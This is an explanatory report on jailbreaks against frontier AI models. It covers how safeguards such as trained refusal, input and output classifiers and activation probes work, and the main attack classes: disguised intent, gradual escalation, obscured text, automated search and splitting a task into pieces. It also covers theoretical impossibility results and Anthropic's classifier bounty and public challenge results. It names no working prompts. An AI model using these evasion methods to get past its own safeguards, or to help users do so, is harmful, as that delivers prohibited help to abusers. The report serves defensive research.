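# Jailbreak attacks on protected frontier AI models and the motives of the people behind them

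## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the people who test them

A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get prohibited help from an AI model despite its developer's measures to prevent it. This report concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. They answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Poisoners and thieves can misuse the same knowledge that toxicologists and network engineers need, so developers add safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from giving prohibited help, from training it to refuse to closing a customer's account. A protected model is one that a company serves with safeguards beyond its trained refusals.

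People have been getting past AI safeguards since the AI boom began in late 2022, and developers have closed one loophole only to see another open, according to *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who runs the security company Gray Swan, said that "determined individuals can bypass them, sometimes without significant effort". His company sells protection against such people, and his remark covers weakly protected models as well as the best protected ones.

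### What counts as a jailbreak

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's primary user. Like any customer, the attacker can send requests and read replies but cannot alter the model. Three other things are often called jailbreaks or appear in the same news stories.

One is prompt injection. In its indirect form, somebody hides instructions in a web page or document, and a model that somebody else is using reads and acts on them. This works because language models receive data and instructions through a single channel. The attacker is a third party who often harms the user, whereas a jailbreaker is the user and wants the model's help. (NIST also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for cases where a user's own text overrides the instructions of whoever runs the application, so the two terms partly overlap.)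 Testers measure the two weaknesses separately. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives prompt-injection results from Gray Swan for late 2026: within 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was hijacked 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%. These rates don't directly measure how readily the same model would help its own user build a weapon.

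Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with a copy can change them to remove the model's safeguards. A few dozen harmful examples have sometimes been enough to undo a model's refusals, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Noam Schwartz, who heads the security company Alice, told The New York Times that removing safeguards was very complicated a year earlier but can now be done on a phone. Tech Against Terrorism, a group that studies extremist use of technology, thinks removal is probably possible for every open-weight model, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test*. When people run such a model on their own machines, no provider monitors their use or can close their accounts.

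Much harmful use involves no jailbreak because no safeguard blocks it. In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of what the cyber safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 are meant to stop and what they are not. Anthropic prohibits ransomware and other malware outright. Penetration testing, in which a client hires someone to break into its network, counts as "high-risk dual use", and Fable 5 blocks it for now. Dual-use knowledge or tasks can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Scanning publicly accessible systems counts as low-risk, and many such requests go through. Debugging, log analysis and questions about historical vulnerabilities count as benign, so a thief can have the model tidy up his code without a jailbreak. Fraud without malware falls outside these safeguards, though others may catch some of it.

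### Why a universal jailbreak matters more than a lucky answer

A single forbidden answer is usually of little use. Someone without training who tried to make a chemical weapon would need help with one step after another, and more help whenever a step went wrong. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, describes what a model would have to do to give such a person significant help. The model would have to answer the vast majority of their questions in enough detail to act on, and its answers would have to be reliably accurate, since a non-expert cannot check them.

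If a project needs 20 answers and a trick works one time in ten, even an attacker who can recognise a good answer on sight will need about 200 attempts. About 180 of those will fail, and each failure leaves a trace that the provider may notice. With a method that works nine times in ten, the same attacker needs about 22 attempts and fails about twice. If each trick works on only one question, the attacker must also find a new trick for each of the 20 answers. A universal jailbreak works on many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each, so the attacker only has to search once for the whole project.

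Studies differ on how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Sharma and colleagues require the vast majority of queries in a domain. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, requires more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares a jailbreak that meets this threshold to a reusable key. The leaderboard's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also records how many of five misuse domains each such jailbreak works in. A jailbreak can therefore be universal by one definition but not by another. Even when testers find no universal jailbreak, many narrower ones may exist. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks that draw out some information in specific circumstances.

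Besides breadth, a jailbreak can give an attacker capability gain, meaning the ability to do things that other available tools don't already allow. Anthropic's draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks adds up scores for both, along with scores for how easy the method is to find and to use, but grading stops if the capability gain is zero. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it. The Frontier Model Forum released a similar scale in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the baseline on this scale also moves as other tools improve, including models with fewer safeguards. So as open-weight models with their safeguards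 removed become more capable, an attacker gains less by jailbreaking a protected model.

### The layers of protection

Developers stack safeguards because each has known gaps. Sharma and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in the next. But safeguards may share gaps, and NIST warns that a detection system built on a language model can fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

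**Trained refusal.** A model trained only on large amounts of text will answer almost anything. The developer then trains it further on example requests paired with suitable replies, including refusals, and rewards the kinds of answer that human or automated raters prefer. After thousands of examples, the model also refuses forbidden requests it has not met before. This training changes the model's behaviour but leaves its underlying knowledge in place, so an unfamiliar wording may still bring that knowledge out. If the developer trains the model too heavily to refuse, it starts declining ordinary medical questions.

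**Input and output classifiers.** A classifier is a smaller automated system that checks whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it. An input classifier checks what the user sends. An output classifier can score the reply as the model produces it, one word or fragment at a time, and cut it off when the score crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more harmful text but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests or answers that get blocked. Anthropic accepted more false positives with Fable 5, for which it set a wider "safety margin" than for earlier models. Classifiers do poorly when an attacker splits a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless.

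**Monitors of internal activity.** As a model processes text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent its intermediate calculations. The simplest monitor, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight learned from examples, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Because the model already computes the activations, a probe adds very little computation or delay, and it can detect a problem even when the visible text looks harmless. Engineers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model, and it may miss cases more complex than those in its training examples. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues built probes into Anthropic's later defences (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). Kumari reports in *Explained* that OpenAI is developing monitors of the same general kind.

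**Review across conversations.** Checks that run during a conversation can miss a project spread over weeks. Providers therefore keep logs and search them afterwards for patterns, which also shows them what their classifiers miss. An attacker who splits the project among several accounts makes the pattern harder to find. Human reviewers take the ambiguous cases. For now they judge context better than automated systems do, but they are slow and few, and their work means that strangers read customers' conversations. Neither kind of review can take back an answer the user already has.

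**Account bans.** When a review identifies an apparent abuser, the provider can close the account, fix the weakness and, in severe cases, inform the police. Companies monitor an enormous volume of traffic and hesitate to ban legitimate customers, so they miss some abusers and act late on others. A banned user can also open another account or try a competitor. FAR.AI expects attackers refused by one model to turn to a competitor's, and concludes that the security of the whole field depends heavily on its weakest model.

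Some professionals need help that general safeguards withhold. Through vetted access, a developer can verify who they are and what they intend, then give them a version with fewer restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of medical researchers who study pathogens for vaccine work. This lets a company block a dangerous task for the public without denying it to everyone, though the approach is only as reliable as the vetting. Anthropic says it expects to block high-risk dual-use work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

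### How attackers go about it

NIST and other surveys describe many jailbreak techniques, most of which fall into a few broad classes. Disguised intent presents a prohibited request as part of something legitimate or fictional. Gradual escalation begins with harmless questions and moves towards the prohibited subject over several exchanges. Obscured text puts a request in a form that the model can still interpret but the safeguards fail to recognise. Automated search uses software, often a second AI model, to generate many variants of a request and keep those that work.

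NIST traces the manual methods to two weaknesses in how developers make models safe. Training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse, and disguised requests exploit that conflict. Models can also process more kinds of text than their safety training covered, so obscured text can get past it. Automated search needs only many attempts and a way to score the replies, so attackers don't have to understand either weakness. Jailbreaks found on an open-weight model sometimes work on a closed one too, so attackers can do some of the searching in private.

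Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of prohibited requests on which an attack obtains the prohibited help. The choice of denominator can change the result greatly. An attacker who fails nine times on one request and succeeds on the tenth has a rate of 10% by attempts and 100% by requests. The test conditions matter as much. An adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or adjusts for the particular defence, is a much harder test than replaying old jailbreaks. Some testers also receive grey-box access, partial inside knowledge such as the classifier's verdict on each attempt. Real attackers would not see this information, so the testers' successes may overstate the danger from outsiders. NIST cautions that tests can also underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck would find.

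### Who keeps trying

When a model refuses a request, most people presumably rephrase it once or give up. A determined user is someone who keeps trying to get prohibited help after a refusal, whatever their motive.

Criminals seeking money have the most obvious use for a jailbroken model, which can help them write ransomware or steal data. But Tom's Hardware points out that black-market services already sell attacks that knock websites offline, so a criminal gains little from a jailbreak that offers the same thing. State groups want access to foreign networks and have the staff to pursue it. According to The Spokesman-Review, Anthropic found through its monitoring that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to infiltrate roughly 30 companies and government agencies.

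People planning violence may need far less from a model than professional hackers do, and researchers have studied their case less systematically. In the pilot run of Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, almost a third of the models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity, despite guardrails. This figure comes from test prompts, so it doesn't show how many real plotters ask models for help or how hard they try after a refusal.

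Paid testers also try to break safeguards, but with the developer's permission and in order to find and fix weaknesses, which is known as red teaming. Developers buy this work from contractors and government institutes, and through bounties open to outsiders. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. Gray Swan (2026) says in a press release that its testing community has more than 23,000 members, but does not separate active members from dormant ones. In August 2026, Gleave and co-authors found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Companies have disputed the severity of findings even from FAR.AI, which Gleave leads and which tests models for several developers.

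Hobbyists attack models in their own time, without a contract. Some jailbreaks circulate widely online, while some discoverers keep theirs secret so that the developer cannot fix the flaw before they have used it. Publication makes the distinction between hobbyists and criminals less clear, because a criminal can use a method that a hobbyist worked out for fun and that the criminal could never have devised. People can also move between groups, for instance by posting jailbreaks one year and collecting bounties the next.

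Researchers study defences and attackers' motives in different ways. To measure a defence, a developer or an institute recruits attackers, fixes the forbidden requests in advance and counts how many the attackers get answered. The test itself gives these attackers a motive, such as a bounty, so their success rate does not show what criminals want or how long they would persist. Evidence on motives comes from court files, interviews and companies' reports on accounts they have closed. These sources describe real purposes, but they cover only people who were caught or agreed to talk, and they seldom record how many others tried and failed.

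## Theoretical arguments on whether jailbreaks can be prevented completely

New loopholes may keep appearing because developers' defenses are still incomplete, or because preventing every jailbreak is impossible. Three groups of researchers have tried to prove that it is impossible, each for a different defense: safety training, filters that judge meaning, and filters that run faster than the model they protect. Each proof depends on assumptions that real models only partly meet.

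### Safety training makes bad behaviour rare, not impossible

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf, Avnery and colleagues studied models whose only safeguards are training and fixed instructions. They concluded that if training has made a behaviour very unlikely but not impossible, some prompt will bring it back, and the prompt need not be long.

"Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models" treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the share of the bad source before any prompt. A prompt that P₋ is more likely to write than P₊ shifts the mixture towards P₋. Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds of the bad source by ten. Six sentences make the odds even, and nine make them a thousand to one in favour of bad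 behaviour. If further training cuts α to one in a billion, the attacker needs only three more sentences to reach the same odds.

The formal version rates every sentence with a score B from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The bad source must have an expected score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sources, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, must also exceed β per sentence. Then for any ε > 0 there is a prompt of (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences that brings the model's expected score below γ + ε. If the developer generates n replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs just (log n)/β more sentences. Fixed safety instructions help more, since the required prompt grows in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the attacker also needs more text to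 outweigh the model's own refusals.

Wolf and colleagues prove that the prompt exists by constructing it from sentences drawn from P₋. But P₋ is a component inside the model that nobody can extract, so for their experiments on Llama 2, an open-weight model, they trained a copy to behave badly and drew sentences from that instead. About three sentences were enough to make the original behave badly too. An outsider attacking a closed model may have no good substitute for P₋, and the theorem puts no limit on how long it would then take to find a working prompt.

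The experiments tested traits such as disagreeableness, which are very different from weapon instructions. The score also covers only the model's next sentence, whereas useful instructions may run to pages. The framework leaves out classifiers, and an input classifier would presumably catch a prompt made of text typical of bad behaviour.

### Filters cannot always judge meaning

A filter meant to stop malware has to determine what a program does. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that, by Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted. Formally, let M be a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory), ⟨M⟩ its description and L(M) the set of inputs it accepts. For any set 𝓛 of permitted behaviours that includes those of some machines but not others, the set {⟨M⟩ : L(M) ∈ 𝓛} is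 undecidable.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply, because real computers have limited memory and models produce limited amounts of text. Even where the theorem applies, a filter could be right about nearly every program people actually write. It could also reject every program it can't verify, which would block all malware along with a great deal of harmless code.

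Their second result does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a user can have the model rewrite its answer using any reversible transformation, and the filter does not know which one. A disguised forbidden text should still count as forbidden, because the user can turn it back. Any harmless-looking text might therefore be a forbidden one in disguise, so the filter has to block either every text up to the length limit or none of them.

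That conclusion assumes that the filter blocks any text that could be a disguise, however unlikely that is. No working filter does this. The proof also assumes that the model carries out the transformation without mistakes and that the filter checks only the answer. A filter that also checks the request may detect the instruction to disguise the answer, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not extend to such filters.

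Their third argument would hold even if a filter judged every single text correctly. A harmful text w can often be written as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where the pieces e₁ to eₙ are harmless and S is the plan for putting them together. If a user requests each piece in a separate conversation, the filter never has the whole in front of it. (Glukhov and colleagues found the same loophole in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where several robots each carry out one innocent-looking step and a man is poisoned.)

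To use this method, the attacker must know S and which pieces to request. In the extreme, someone could obtain a forbidden document one letter at a time, but only if they already knew what it said. So a professional who wants to save time gains more from splitting a task than a novice who doesn't know the steps. The later paper *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) defines a measure of how much a series of k answers is expected to reveal about a forbidden one, and proposes adding randomness to the replies to keep that amount below a chosen limit.

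Glukhov and colleagues therefore treat jailbreaks as a computer security problem, since engineers in that field often tolerate flaws they cannot eliminate. They recommend access controls and user monitoring, which do not depend on judging each text correctly.

### Fast filters can miss what a slower model can work out

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a filter has to be fast and inexpensive to run, so it usually does far less computation than the model it protects. The paper proves that somebody could create a model, and a way of writing prompts for it, such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

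The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In one version, the solver must compute r raised to the power 2ᵗ, modulo a large number n. The puzzle's maker knows the two prime factors of n and can use them to take a shortcut. Everyone else has to square a number t times in a row, and using more computers does not speed this up.

A program that writes text uses random numbers to choose its words. Ball and colleagues replace those numbers with a puzzle that looks random but contains a hidden harmful request, so the resulting prompt reads like any other. In their proof, the model recovers the numbers from the text, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that must decide before it could solve the puzzle cannot distinguish it from ordinary random numbers.

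For any generator G of innocent prompts with enough variety, there exist a model M′ and a second generator G′, about as fast as G, whose prompts can make M′ produce harmful output. If time-lock puzzles exist, every filter F that runs significantly faster than M′ accepts a prompt from G′ with almost the same probability as one from G. To be usable, such a filter must accept innocent prompts, so it accepts the harmful ones too.

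Attackers can write prompts for M′ with little computation, but M′ was designed for the proof. The theorem doesn't establish that Claude or GPT would respond to such prompts, or how hard it would be to find prompts that do work on them. Ball and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the model's behaviour may be contrived. In the conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball, Gluch and colleagues reply that an outside body may impose a filter without access to a model's internals. Such a filter has to work on every model, so one model on which it fails is enough to make their point. This is a good reply for a regulator who wants one filter for the whole industry, but a company protecting a single model that it built only needs its filter to work on that model. The paper also reports small tests in which disguised prompts generally got past two published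 filters more often than undisguised ones.

A developer could in principle run a filter as powerful as the model. This would be slow and expensive, and the developer would also have to make sure the filter itself was safe. The conference version cites Llama Guard 4, a published filter with about 12 billion parameters, as an example of how much smaller filters usually are than leading models.

Ball and colleagues prove that, for some model and some measure of harm, no efficient output filter can separate harmful answers from safe ones, even if the filter does more computation than the model. The harm in this result lies in an answer's long-term consequences, which may take far more computation to work out than the filter can do. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. Instructions for a weapon are usually easier to recognise,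 and the theorem does not rule out filtering harm that is easy to recognise.

These theorems apply only to filters that have no access to the model's internals, so they don't show whether the activation probes in Anthropic's later defences work. Quanta Magazine wrote in *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) that systems like ChatGPT's filters "can never be completely safe", but Ball and colleagues' theorems don't support a claim that broad.

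Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that if training only makes harmful outputs rarer, a filter with limited computation may leave some of them in place. When they tested several models, the measured rate of harmful output fell as they gave the filters more computation, then levelled off above zero. But they identified harmful output largely by keywords, and a method that mislabels some harmless text as harmful can produce the same result by itself. Their theoretical arguments that filters "may fail" also fall short of a full proof.

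### Why a developer cannot simply block more

A service that refused every request would be immune to jailbreaks but useless, so Ball and colleagues require a filter to let innocent prompts through. Glukhov and colleagues consider restricting a model to a list of approved requests and answers, which would turn it into something like a large lookup table. A less drastic option is to tighten a classifier's threshold, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's "safety margin".

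Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it blocks. Precision is the share of blocked exchanges that are harmful. If π is the proportion of all exchanges that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)). When π is tiny, even a very small f can make f(1 − π) larger than rπ, which means that most blocked exchanges are harmless.

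Take an invented service with 100 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | about 50,000 | about 99,949,000 | 99,999,000 |

The classifier misses 50 harmful exchanges and blocks about 50,000 harmless ones. Of the roughly 50,950 exchanges it blocks, 950 are harmful, a precision of about 2%. Catching all 1,000 harmful exchanges would hardly change that, because the classifier would still block about 50,000 harmless ones. A company that banned every customer whose exchange was blocked would mostly ban innocent people, and one that sent every blocked exchange to human reviewers would have them read about 50 harmless exchanges for each harmful one.

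If the developer lowers the threshold until recall reaches 99% and the false-positive rate rises to 0.5%, the classifier misses 10 harmful exchanges instead of 50, but it blocks about 500,000 harmless ones. For each additional harmful exchange it catches, it blocks more than 11,000 additional harmless ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the 40 additional harmful exchanges contained. A developer might well accept it to stop help with a biological weapon, but not to stop help with a crude phishing email.

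A false-positive rate of 0.05% is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, and the system would have refused 0.05% of it. That figure includes correct refusals, but it is close to the false-positive rate if harmful requests are rare. Sharma and colleagues reported that Anthropic's earlier classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The two tests used different traffic and counted different things, but they suggest that a better classifier can reduce false positives without a looser threshold.

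The 95% recall in the example is an average over all harmful exchanges. Skilled attackers look for whatever the classifier misses and can try again after a failure, so the 50 misses might include a disproportionate share of exchanges with the people the developer most wants to stop. No threshold can separate a defender's dual-use request from a thief's if the two are worded identically.

### Security as a matter of cost

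Many security researchers think safeguards against jailbreaks are worth having even if all of them can be broken, because breaking them takes time and resources. One of these researchers, Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that for any finite set of guardrails, there is a prompt that defeats it. His proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no consistent finite set of axioms can prove every truth of arithmetic. The proof doesn't give attackers a way to find that prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026). Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, updates after each discovery and preparations to limit the damage, until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

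*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) gives the minimum number of queries an attacker needs as N = log(1/ε) / I, where ε is the error rate the attacker will accept and I is the amount of useful information each reply reveals. With ε at 1%, the minimum is about 660 queries if each reply reveals 0.01 bits, but only about 13 if each reveals 0.51 bits. Tests on seven models followed roughly this pattern. When attackers could read a model's reasoning or its raw word probabilities, the typical number of queries for a jailbreak dropped from thousands to tens. Developers can therefore make attacks take more queries by hiding such information, even if a jailbreak always exists.

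Other work offers limited guarantees. The earlier defence SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters characters in each and goes by the majority of the results. Its original guarantee relied on the assumption that a jailbreak always stops working once enough characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, say that this rarely holds, and instead calculate a probability that the jailbreak survives the changes. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, delete random parts of the user's text instead. On Llama 3, this cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless tasks. Their guarantee covers every variant of a prompt that differs in no more than a set number of places. It doesn't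 cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request, so it is compatible with the impossibility results.

A developer may be able to decide whether to release a model without proof that jailbreaks can or can't be prevented completely. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out an argument that safeguards keep expected large-scale harm below a chosen threshold. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots the number of answers each person obtains against the time spent. The developer adjusts these curves for safeguards tested separately, such as account bans, and extends them to estimate what real attackers would achieve. This method can treat a jailbreak as an acceptable risk if it takes a skilled team months, but probably not if it takes an afternoon. The accuracy of the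 estimate depends on how good the red team is.

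## Classifier experiments and prize competitions

To estimate what real attackers would achieve, a developer needs to know how long skilled people took to break a particular defence, or how long they tried and failed. Since 2025, Anthropic has published several tests of this kind on classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the results don't show how well Claude resists requests for ransomware or fraud. Outsiders attacked with permission and could win money in most of these tests, and also in a much larger competition on AI agents that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute.

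### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Sharma and colleagues begin with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. Their published example, on chemical weapons, blocks conversations about acquiring, producing or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and allows subjects such as cooking, cleaning products and school chemistry. The list of allowed subjects proved essential for keeping false positives down.

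A version of Claude that has not been trained to refuse then writes questions and answers on all of these subjects. Other models remove accidental refusals, translate and paraphrase the examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Sharma and colleagues add harmless text from contractors so that the classifiers also learn what ordinary use looks like. If somebody discovers a new danger, the developer can edit the list of subjects and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

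These examples train two classifiers, both language models. The input classifier learns to block harmful requests and attempts to agree on a code that would make the answer meaningless to anyone who hadn't seen the question. The output classifier checks only the answer and updates its score after each token (a word or part of a word).

Each training answer has a single label y, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. In use, however, the output classifier has to judge answers that are still unfinished. Sharma and colleagues therefore train it to predict the final label from every possible stopping point. For an answer of T tokens, they minimise

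L = λ·L_NTP + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ), summed over t = 1 to T.

pₜ is the predicted probability, after t tokens, that the complete answer will be harmful. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as pₜ moves away from y. L_NTP is the usual penalty for poor next-token predictions, and λ sets its weight. Early in training, pₜ is the classifier's current score. Over the first three quarters of training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace it with the highest score so far in the answer, which matches real use, where one high score ends the answer. They make the change gradually because training on the highest score alone teaches the classifier from only one token per answer, which can make training unstable.

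The user has already seen the beginning of an answer by the time the classifier stops it. Sharma and colleagues tested how much this reveals by cutting off blocked answers where the classifier would have stopped them. Across about 10,000 attacks, 117 of these fragments still contained harmful information.

### The prototype test

Anthropic recruited attackers for its prototype through HackerOne. It received 800 applications, had Claude 3 Opus grade most applicants for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Over two months, participants tried to make a protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. The top reward, $15,000, was for a single method that worked on all ten. An answer passed if its score for relevant detail was at least half that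 of a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

Nobody found such a method. Participants submitted 113 reports, and nine passed on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues raised the pass mark to the full detail of an unprotected model, no report passed on more than five, though the most successful participant reached six by combining several methods. More than 30 reports passed on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so a different set of ten questions might have produced a different result.

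Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues counted the periods when each participant was sending queries and calibrated the total against the hours participants reported. Their central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants may have exaggerated their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

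Many of the best-scoring reports owed their scores more to weaknesses in the grading than to getting past the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless. Others obtained very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms. Sharma and colleagues judged some of these answers much less useful than those of an unprotected model, so the scores probably overstate what the attackers got. One report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak relied on a programming error, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the classifiers, but a real attacker could have used the error too.

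The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The test therefore showed that a very strict classifier can withstand thousands of hours of attack, but not whether a usable one can.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial success would help somebody with a long project. They assumed that a person completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on their best participant, they supposed that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest. The average chance of completing a step then falls from 95% to 77%. For a project of 50 steps, the chance of completing all of them falls from about 8% to about two in a million. (Sharma and colleagues simulated the process and reported a median reduction of about 100,000-fold.)

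This calculation allows only one try at each step. If the attacker could recognise a failure and make up to three independent tries, the same figures would give a 54% chance of finishing. Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative and acknowledge that a non-expert could recover from some errors by asking again.

### The revised classifiers and the public challenge

For the revised version, Sharma and colleagues built the classifiers from a smaller model, expanded the list of harmless subjects and reset the thresholds. Anthropic reported that in automated tests, 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. Using the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power than running the model alone. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, though Sharma and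 colleagues found a more noticeable rise for questions about chemistry.

Some of the 10,000 prompts used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, and some were aimed specifically at classifiers. But the prompts were fixed in advance, whereas a human attacker would have adjusted them after seeing them fail.

Anthropic tested the revised approach against human attackers from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could use a public website to try to get a protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. In all, 13,960 people tried the system, in more than 800,000 chats and for an estimated 10,000 hours or more. Anthropic counted only the 339 people who passed at least one level as "jailbreakers". They spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats.

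Four entrants, one of them a team of two, passed every level on the sixth and seventh days, after nobody had done so in the first five. Anthropic judged that the team had found a universal jailbreak. A second entrant's method was borderline, because he had to supply parts of one answer himself and adapt the method for several other questions. The remaining two had answers to all eight questions but no single method that qualified as universal. Anthropic had promised $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first person to pass every level by any means. It added rewards for the other two and paid $55,000 in total.

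Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. The grader made few mistakes that affected results, and Anthropic calculated that rerunning it would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions.

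Testers found no universal jailbreak in about 4,720 hours with the prototype, but found one within about 3,700 hours with the revised system. The revised system refused far fewer harmless requests, which may have made it easier to break. The difference could also be luck, since the two tests produced only one universal jailbreak.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that still worked on the original design. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through harmless material. In the other, the attacker gets the model to word its answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the question. Both exploit the use of separate classifiers to check the question and the answer.

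Such disguises can also make the model less competent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, but only 49% under one of these attacks and 32.3% under another. A novice using them would get more wrong answers and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two attacks because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

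Cunningham and colleagues first improved on the original pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question as the model writes. It made disguised answers easier to catch but cost 50% more to run than the original pair. To save money, they then put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small classifier screens everything and passes about 10% of traffic to the larger one, which decides whether to refuse. Because the small classifier never refuses anything by itself, it can flag many harmless exchanges without annoying customers. However, the larger classifier never checks attacks that the small one misses.

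In the final system, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. After each token, it computes a score zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b, where ψₜ contains activations from every layer of the model, and W and b are numbers learned in training. Cunningham and colleagues changed the usual training method in two ways. They average the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger the probe. They also give each position in the text a weight

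wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ),

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the weight favours high scores. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns to weapons. Without the weights, training would push the probe to rate that opening as about 50% likely to be harmful. With them, the probe can give the opening a low score at almost no penalty, while a high score anywhere in a harmless answer carries a large one.

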